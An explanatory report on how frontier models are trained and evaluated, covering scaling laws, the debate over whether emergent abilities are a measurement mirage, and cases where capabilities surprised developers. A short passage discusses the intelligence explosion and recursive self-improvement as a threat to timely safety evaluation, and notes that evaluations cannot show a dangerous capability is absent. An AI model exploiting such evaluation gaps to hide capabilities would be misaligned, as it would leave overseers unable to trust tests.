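# Unexpected capabilities in frontier AI training, and the difficulty of knowing when a dangerous threshold has been crossed

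## How frontier models are trained and how their capabilities come to be known

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make them by running a learning procedure over very large collections of text and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The company chooses the data, the procedure and the amount of computing power, but it does not specify what the finished model will be able to do. It finds that out largely by testing the model after training.

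Some of the abilities that turn up are dangerous. A model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, calls for stronger safeguards. A number of developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they say they must strengthen their safeguards. A threshold is useful only if the developer can tell whether a model has crossed it, and in some cases developers could not. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, records that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

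### The steps of a training run

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Before training, these numbers are random. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

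In pretraining, the first stage, the training program feeds the network a passage, checks the probability the network assigned to the actual next token, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answers. Predicting the next token well takes a good deal of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that predicting the end of a sentence about the square root of 4 involves arithmetic, and that predicting the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own* involves a fact about literature. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

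The usual measure of a training run's size is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. That is about 80 times as much as in this example.

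During the training run, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's weights at that moment. Checkpoints let engineers resume training after a hardware failure. They are also working models, so researchers can test them while the run continues. Each test covers only one moment, and researchers have to infer what changed between checkpoints by comparing them. A pretraining checkpoint has also had none of the later training, so it may fail at tasks that the finished model will do easily.

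After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In one version, the score reflects which of two answers people prefer. In another, common for mathematics and programming, a program checks whether the answer is correct. Developers have used the second version to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Because the score depends on the result, training can strengthen any method that leads to a good score, including methods no engineer had in mind.

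Later stages of training now contribute more to a model's capabilities, so one can learn less from pretraining alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model and the version trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. At that time it was reasonable to regard pretraining as the source of nearly all of a model's ability. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining then took 90 to 99 percent of total training compute, and notes that later stages can now use significant compute and raise capabilities too. Bengio and colleagues found that, from January 2025, improvements came increasingly from training after pretraining and from giving models more computing time when they answer.

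### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss is the average error of a pretrained model in predicting held-out text, meaning text that was not in its training data. For a text of n tokens, the formula is

L = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, having seen all the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power L, which is why "log-perplexity" and "loss" are two names for one number.

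Suppose the held-out text is "Snow fell all night", and count each word as one token.

| Word | Probability the model gave it | −ln of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| fell | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| all | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| night | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 5.55, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.39. The perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words.

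If a better model gives "fell" a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three words unchanged, the loss drops to 1.21 and the perplexity to about 3.4. A third model that improved by the same amount on "all" instead of "fell" would have the same loss. The loss measures how much prediction has improved on average, but not which words or kinds of knowledge the improvement came from. In a real test set of millions of tokens, a model could become much better at a rare and difficult kind of passage while the average barely changed.

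Perplexity depends on how a developer's software splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing only models that split it in the same way. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining.

### Scaling laws

Loss is still the quantity that developers can forecast best. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the network's shape, such as its depth and width, made little difference within a wide range. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. In its basic form, for compute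 C, it reads

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, while c stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues left c out, but later researchers got a better fit by including it. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation of c as irreducible loss, the unpredictability of natural text itself. Even a perfect predictor would have this loss, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine what comes next.

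Under the power law, loss falls steadily as compute grows, but even modest reductions take large increases in compute. If b = −0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Using ten thousand times the compute would still leave about 63 percent of the reducible loss.

OpenAI tested the formula on GPT-4. It fitted the formula to smaller models trained in the same way, with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss on its own code that was not in the training data. The forecast proved accurate, which is a strong result because the team made it shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

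OpenAI's forecast, though, was of average prediction error. The company also successfully forecast the pass rate on a set of programming problems, but reported that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, for example, accuracy had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* contrasts the well-established literature on how pretraining performance scales with the continuing difficulty of forecasting particular capabilities. Researchers call a capability "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores.

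Scaling laws have further limits even as forecasts of loss. They are observed regularities whose cause is still unclear, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges, so no theory predicts where they should stop holding. A fitted curve also applies to only one training recipe. OpenAI could extrapolate to GPT-4 because its small models shared GPT-4's training method, and a developer that improves its data or algorithms has to fit a new curve. How fast loss falls can therefore change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes OpenAI figures in which loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

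### Benchmarks and evaluations

In conventional software, a programmer who wants a program to sort a list writes instructions for sorting it, and anyone who reads the code can see that the ability is there. For a neural network, programmers write the procedure that adjusts the weights. After training, the weights still look like billions of random numbers, so reading them does not reveal the model's abilities in the same way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the abilities of a new model as "discovered, not designed". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed" and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. In a later essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes the many other techniques of AI development as mostly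 ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes out of one simple process, training a predictor.

Researchers discover a model's capabilities through evaluation, which means any organised attempt to find out what a model can do or tends to do. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which makes different models' scores comparable. MMLU, for example, consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on it in 2023, compared with 70 percent for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Leading models have since passed 90 percent, which leaves little room for differences between newer models to show in their scores.

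Benchmarks take little effort to run, but their scores are easy to misread. If the questions have leaked into the training data, a problem called contamination, the score partly reflects memorization. While checking GPT-4, OpenAI discovered that portions of a benchmark called BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training set, and it dropped that benchmark from its results. A high score may also overstate how well a model would do in practice, because real work is messier than exam questions.

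Other evaluations test more directly whether a model is dangerous, but they take far more work. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with access to a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, and RAND then scored the plans. The models of the time did not seem to help. It took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and carry out the experiment.

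A negative result of that sort is weaker evidence than a positive one. A model that solves a problem under fair conditions has shown that it can, but a failure may reflect a lack of ability or, equally, a poor prompt, missing tools or too little time. Language models improved sharply at adding large numbers once researchers asked them to work step by step, with no change to the weights. The ability had been within the models' reach, but earlier tests had not brought it out. Researchers call the work of bringing out such abilities elicitation. CSET concludes that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, which is a problem for a developer that has promised to show that a model is below a threshold.

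### The intelligence explosion

The ability to design better AI would affect every other capability. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in a 1965 paper on what he called ultraintelligent machines, which would far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, at an accelerating pace. This requires only that AI become good enough at AI research for each improvement to speed up the next, whereas Good's version required a machine that surpassed people at everything.

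Researchers disagree about whether the loop would accelerate or run into limits such as slow experiments and scarce chips. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found very little empirical understanding of how such feedback works. By September Pachocki had a "strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that increasingly drives its own development. He has seen evidence that outsiders have not, so they have little means of checking his judgement.

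If such a loop did begin, early warning would be valuable because the rest of the safety process takes time. A trial like RAND's, which takes a year, is slow but usable when models improve at a moderate pace. If AI research sped up several times over, its results would apply to a model several generations out of date, and newer models might already have crossed other thresholds. The start of the loop may also be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress, since developers have used AI tools in their own research for years.

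For this threshold and the others, much depends on what a developer can know about a model and how early. Before a training run, the developer can draw on scaling laws and results from smaller models. During the run, it can watch the loss and test checkpoints, and afterwards it can evaluate the finished model for as long as it is willing to wait. How well can this evidence show that a model has a dangerous capability, or that it lacks one?

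## What "emergent" means and whether the sudden jumps are real

When researchers call a capability emergent, they may mean that small models lack it, that it appeared suddenly, that nobody predicted it, or that the developer never trained the model for it. Some capabilities fit all four descriptions, but many fit only one or two. The difference matters for safety because developers can prepare for a sudden change if they predict it, and a gradual change can still surprise them if they aren't measuring the right thing.

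### Origin of the idea

The physicist Philip Anderson popularised the idea of emergence in his 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued that large systems have properties nobody could work out from their parts alone. In 2022 two groups of researchers described something similar in language models.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model's loss falls predictably with scale, while its individual skills can change abruptly. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion parameters got 8 percent right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. The paper compares predicting a specific skill to predicting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than predicting the average for the season.

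Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most researchers now use. An ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper.

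Wei and colleagues collected published results for several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Their main examples used few-shot prompting, in which the model is given a few solved problems in the prompt and then answers a new one, with no change to its weights. As training compute grew, performance on these tasks stayed near chance at first, then rose well above it. The table gives the training compute of the first model in each family to show the ability.

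| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Benefit from chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average over all subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

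A flat scaling curve can be misleading, as it was for Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Google then trained PaLM, which scored above chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute and no major design change.

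The scale at which an ability appears varies between models and training methods. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, but LaMDA needed about five times as much. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM managed 14 tasks on which larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had scored near chance, perhaps because of better training data. At first, training models to follow instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar results with 11 billion. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model is too small to have an ability just because earlier models of that size lacked it.

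### Four meanings of the word

Three examples help to separate the meanings of "emergent." Multi-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, helps large models but not small ones. Models improve smoothly at answering trivia questions from memory as they get larger.

| | Multi-digit addition | Chain-of-thought prompting | Trivia questions |
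|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in small models | Almost: under 1 percent correct | Yes: no benefit below about 10²³ FLOP | No |
| Sudden | Yes if the whole answer must be right; much less so if each digit counts | The benefit begins at a particular scale | No |
| Unpredicted | Yes, judging by small models' accuracy | Yes, judging by its effect on small models | No |
| Not trained for | Yes | Yes in 2022, but not in later reasoning models | Yes |

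The ability to answer trivia questions is emergent only in the sense that nobody set out to train for it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) points out that several studies use the word this way for abilities such as legal reasoning and analogy. By this standard, almost everything a base model can do is emergent, including skills that improve slowly and predictably. An ability can also stop being emergent once developers train for it. In 2022, people used prompts to get chain-of-thought reasoning from models that had no special training for it, but reasoning models have had that training.

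Whether small models appear to lack an ability depends on which small models exist and how carefully someone has tested them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which people used only large models. Those models would have the same abilities as they do now, but no one would have reason to call the abilities emergent, because no one would know that small models struggled with them.

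A sudden change can still be predictable. Water freezes suddenly, but at a known temperature. An ability that can't be predicted from small models' accuracy may be predictable from a finer measurement. The kind of task is little help in predicting which abilities will emerge. Two members of Wei's team sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-bench by hand and found no clear pattern in which kinds were emergent. They had not expected that a relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks would be emergent.

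Krakauer and colleagues think language-model researchers use "emergent" too loosely in all these senses. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole becomes possible and predicts its behaviour without the details of the parts. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking each molecule. An emergent property doesn't have to appear suddenly or surprise anyone. For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues would require good performance on a task and evidence that the network has reorganised internally in a way that allows such a simpler description.

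In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt this stricter standard and note that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against it. The objection is a good reason not to draw deep conclusions from a jump on a graph. It matters less to a developer who needs to know whether the next model will be able to do something dangerous that the last one could not.

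### The argument that emergence is a mirage

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the best-known challenge to the idea that abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably. It argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models.

They begin with the scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of getting a token right is e raised to the power −L, where L is the loss on that token, so this probability rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the answer is k tokens long and that the researcher gives credit only if every token is right. If the errors are independent of one another, the expected score is

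accuracy ≈ pᵏ

where p is the probability of getting one token right. When k is large, this score stays close to zero until p is high, then rises steeply. The model has improved steadily throughout, but a graph of the score shows a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

The effect is easy to see in a task of 30 steps that must all succeed.

| Reliability per step | Average number of steps done correctly | Chance that all 30 succeed |
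|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

Between the second row and the last, the average number of correct steps rises by a tenth, from 27 to 29.7, while the chance of finishing the task rises more than seventeenfold. Someone who looked only at whether the model finished the task would conclude that it had suddenly learned to do it.

The GPT-3 addition results look less dramatic when analyzed the same way. If we treat a three-digit sum as three independent steps, 8 percent accuracy corresponds to getting each digit right about 43 percent of the time, and 80 percent accuracy to about 93 percent. The tenfold jump in accuracy becomes slightly more than a doubling over a thirteenfold increase in model size.

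Multiple-choice tests create a jump in a different way. The model gets a point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other, so its probability for the right option can climb for a long time without earning a point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a test reports only how often a model's underlying score Z exceeds a cutoff τ. The reported result, P(Z > τ), can then change sharply while Z changes smoothly.

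Schaeffer and colleagues identify two more measurement problems. A small test may not detect a low success rate. At 0.80 reliability per step, the 30-step task succeeds about once in 800 attempts, so a test of 100 attempts would most likely record no successes. Researchers have also tested few large models. The Gopher models in Wei's survey go straight from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion, so even a gradual improvement would look like a jump.

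### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their argument on GPT-3 and its instruction-trained versions, which they had multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models were above chance on the original score, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

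Their second test used published results on BIG-bench. If emergence were a property of models and tasks, it should show up under any reasonable score, but they found signs of it under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores. Two scores, multiple-choice grading and exact matching of the answer, accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-made list. On several tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities the model gives to the options. They also warned that BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, score and model family that some might look emergent by chance.

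The third test created jumps on purpose. The researchers trained small image networks whose performance improved smoothly with size, then changed the scoring. One family learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and an "emergent" ability appeared when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a cutoff. Networks that recognised handwritten characters showed the same effect when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

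These results show convincingly that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but not that every jump has this cause. The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version is more cautious, calling it "possibly responsible for some" of the claimed ones and allowing that others might be genuine.

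Berti and colleagues raise several objections to the tests themselves. Token edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724, it is wrong by 7,000 but may be only one token away from the correct answer, 9724. The graphs of the larger test use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent looks modest. The BIG-bench analysis also used a strict criterion for emergence, requiring the gap between the best and worst scores to be more than 100 times the typical difference between neighbouring models. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would have a ratio of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump.

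### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Scoring does not seem to explain all of the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already tested continuous scores in 2022, with mixed results. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even in small models whose accuracy was near chance, as the mirage argument predicts. But on three tasks where the model had to write its own answer, the jump remained even under scores that give partial credit.

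On the multiple-choice tasks, they found that the loss improved before the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. As models grew, the loss at first fell on the wrong options as well as the right one. At a certain scale the two losses separated, and accuracy then rose.

The most detailed evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

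Performance improved steadily from the beginning on eight of the benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same turning point. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this didn't reflect a gain in knowledge. If a question has four options, each equally likely to be right, a model that always bets everything on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75 without knowing any more about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge, and the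 models reached those only after the loss fell below the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects the LaMDA results in the mirage paper, where by their reckoning only the largest model beat guessing.

The experiment supports calling the ability "emergent" in the sense that it was absent and then present, even on a continuous score. It gives less support to the sense of a sudden jump, because performance climbed gradually after the turning point. The value of 2.2 is specific to these models' data and tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning level.

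Chance may also affect whether a capability seems to appear suddenly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing. As size increased, the share of successful models rose mostly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model of each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

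They found a similar split in language models with 500 million parameters. They reset the upper part of a trained model 80 times, with different random values, and trained each copy further on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the training mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, one group still scored near zero while the other scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around or above the guessing level. The split at the 10 percent mixture also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created it.

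Much of what these copies learned was how to answer multiple-choice questions, which suggests that some jumps on MMLU have little to do with knowledge. But the format probably doesn't explain all of Du's results. The reading test in that experiment was also multiple-choice, but scores on it improved from the start, and GSM8K, which is not multiple-choice, had the same threshold as the exams.

Zhao and colleagues worked with small models, and nobody has trained a frontier model hundreds of times to see how much the results vary. If their finding holds at that scale, a developer that trains one very large model sees only one of the possible results. Even an accurate forecast might give only a probability that the model will have a certain ability.

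The largest survey of models, however, found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, analysed two sets of public results covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. This is good evidence against a single size at which all models acquire an ability. It is weaker evidence about individual models, because if each one improves suddenly but at a different size, the average over thousands of them will still be smooth. Berti and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The models' memory of the biographies improved abruptly as model size increased, and this was visible in the loss.

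### What the dispute means for safety

In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The article suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities in larger models. This goes further than the evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and much of the worry would remain even if the mirage argument were entirely correct.

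One reason is that many real tasks are all-or-nothing. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post that replies to Schaeffer and colleagues, gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The steady gain in height explains the sharp rise, but the rise is still real. Long chains of reasoning are similar, because one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. If an AI system had to complete 30 steps on its own to break into a computer network, getting 27 right might achieve nothing.

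The smoother score, average performance per step, is the better guide when a person does part of the work. Someone who can carry out three difficult steps but not the other 27 might get a great deal of help from a model that usually fails at the whole task. A developer that measured only complete successes could therefore miss the danger when a threshold concerns help to novices. When the threshold concerns what an AI system does by itself, the per-step average could make a dangerous change look small.

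The formula pᵏ is also only a rough guide to these cases, because real errors are not independent and models can sometimes correct them. Suppose a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, then learns to notice and repair half of its mistakes. It now gets 95 percent of steps right after corrections, and its chance of completing 30 steps rises from 4 to 21 percent. A test of single steps that allowed no corrections would show no improvement.

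Still, developers can apply the work of Schaeffer and colleagues by measuring the probability of correct answers, or the success rate of each step, which may show progress long before the model completes a task. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several such checks before anyone calls an ability emergent, including using a continuous score, varying the prompts, and looking inside the network for measurements that change before the visible jump.

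All of these checks require the developer to know which task to examine and how to break it into parts. Windows on Theory doubts that developers can usually do this for a complex task that no model has yet solved. If so, even a perfect forecast of the loss might not reveal which new tasks a model with ten times the compute could do.

Abilities are even harder to detect when nobody has thought to test for them. Ganguli and colleagues observe that people can give a language model almost any input, so an ability may remain unknown until someone writes a prompt that calls for it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. A different scoring method would not have helped, because scores cover only the abilities that someone has decided to test.

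## Capabilities that surprised their developers

The players who got AI Dungeon to discuss any topic had found an ability that GPT-3 already had. By contrast, the small GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition, while the largest could. The first case is a late discovery, in which the model has the capability but nobody has yet tried an input that shows it. The second is a late arrival, in which the capability does not exist until models reach a certain size or go through a certain kind of training. Researchers can often tell which has happened by retesting an old model. If its unchanged weights can do the task with a new prompt, the capability was a late discovery.

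A developer can catch a capability that emerges late in training by running the right tests before release. If the capability is discovered only after release, the public may already have been using the model for months, and the developer may have based its safeguards on tests that missed it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Before 2019, researchers usually trained a separate system for each language task, using thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues described OpenAI's attempt to do without these examples. They trained GPT-2 only to predict the text of millions of web pages, then tested it on tasks such as summarization and translation, hoping for some success. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 did as well as or better than three of four comparison systems without using CoQA's 127,000 training examples.

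GPT-2 learned to translate some French even though OpenAI's researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages from its training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained in roughly 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. According to daviddmc's notes on the paper, the researchers prompted GPT-2 with pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign, and took whatever came next as the translation. GPT-2 translated poorly into French and somewhat better into English, where it beat some earlier systems that had also learned without paired translations. Radford and colleagues called this "surprising to us" because of the filtering, and OpenAI's announcement described "surprising results without any fine-tuning" on several tasks. The researchers found the ability during their first evaluation. The result is an early sign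 that removing nearly all the data on a subject may not remove the ability.

A later claim of this kind was exaggerated. In 2023 the television programme *60 Minutes* described AI systems as "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". CSET points out that this was never part of any scientific definition of emergence. The programme's example was a Google model that had supposedly picked up Bengali without training on it. But Google's paper on PaLM, apparently the model in question, lists Bengali as 0.026 percent of the training data, or about 200 million tokens.

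OpenAI had planned to test GPT-3, its 2020 model, on arithmetic and found the ability straight away. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper describing the model, Brown, Mann and colleagues also checked whether it had memorised the answers. They searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17.

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told the investment firm a16z that GPT-3's ability to program in Python "really surprised" him. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news report of a talk in which Amodei said OpenAI had noticed during training that the model could write Python and speak Italian. After release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded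 that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs in early tests, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to. On the paper's new benchmark of 164 programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, while a 12-billion-parameter model trained on public code solved 28.8 percent. Someone who relied on that benchmark alone would have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't program, and would have missed the early sign of ability that led OpenAI to train the second model.

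### Chain-of-thought prompting

Of these cases, chain-of-thought prompting had the longest delay between training and discovery. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, and researchers at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting under that name about 20 months later, in January 2022. In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the prompt didn't need to include worked examples. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the accuracy of an instruction-trained successor to GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent.

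The date of discovery is slightly unclear. Reynolds and McDonell had suggested in early 2021 that prompts could get GPT-3 to split a problem into steps, but they did not measure the effect across many benchmarks, and the idea spread slowly. Either way, the technique did not come from the company that had trained the model.

Wei and colleagues found that small models gain nothing from chain-of-thought prompting, so the ability to use intermediate steps appeared only in larger models. It then went largely unnoticed in the models that had it. Anyone who tested GPT-3's mathematical ability in 2020 would have underestimated it, however many questions they asked, unless they had thought of this kind of prompt. CSET warns that evaluations will keep underestimating models' capabilities if they don't account for techniques that people may invent later.

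### Reasoning in o1 and DeepSeek-R1

By 2024, developers were training models to reason instead of relying on users to prompt them to do so. OpenAI announced o1 that September, having used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, so the improvement itself was no surprise. On AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, o1 solved an average of 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the model had also learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change its approach when one wasn't working. The company did not publish the scoring rules, so outsiders could not tell how much it had rewarded these habits directly.

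DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave a much clearer account in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. It trained an experimental model called R1-Zero from a base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward had two parts:

- **Accuracy.** A program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, or ran the model's code against tests.
- **Format.** The model had to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

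DeepSeek did not reward R1-Zero for reasoning at length, checking its work or trying another method, but all three became more common during training. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. At one checkpoint, the researchers noticed that the model stopped partway through a derivation, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started again. R1-Zero also often mixed languages in its reasoning, so for the finished R1 they added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its scores.

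It is less clear that reinforcement learning created these behaviours. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's base model already produced "aha" passages before any of this training. It also found that a quirk in the training formula favoured longer wrong answers, which could account for part of the growth in length. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models solved as many problems or more.

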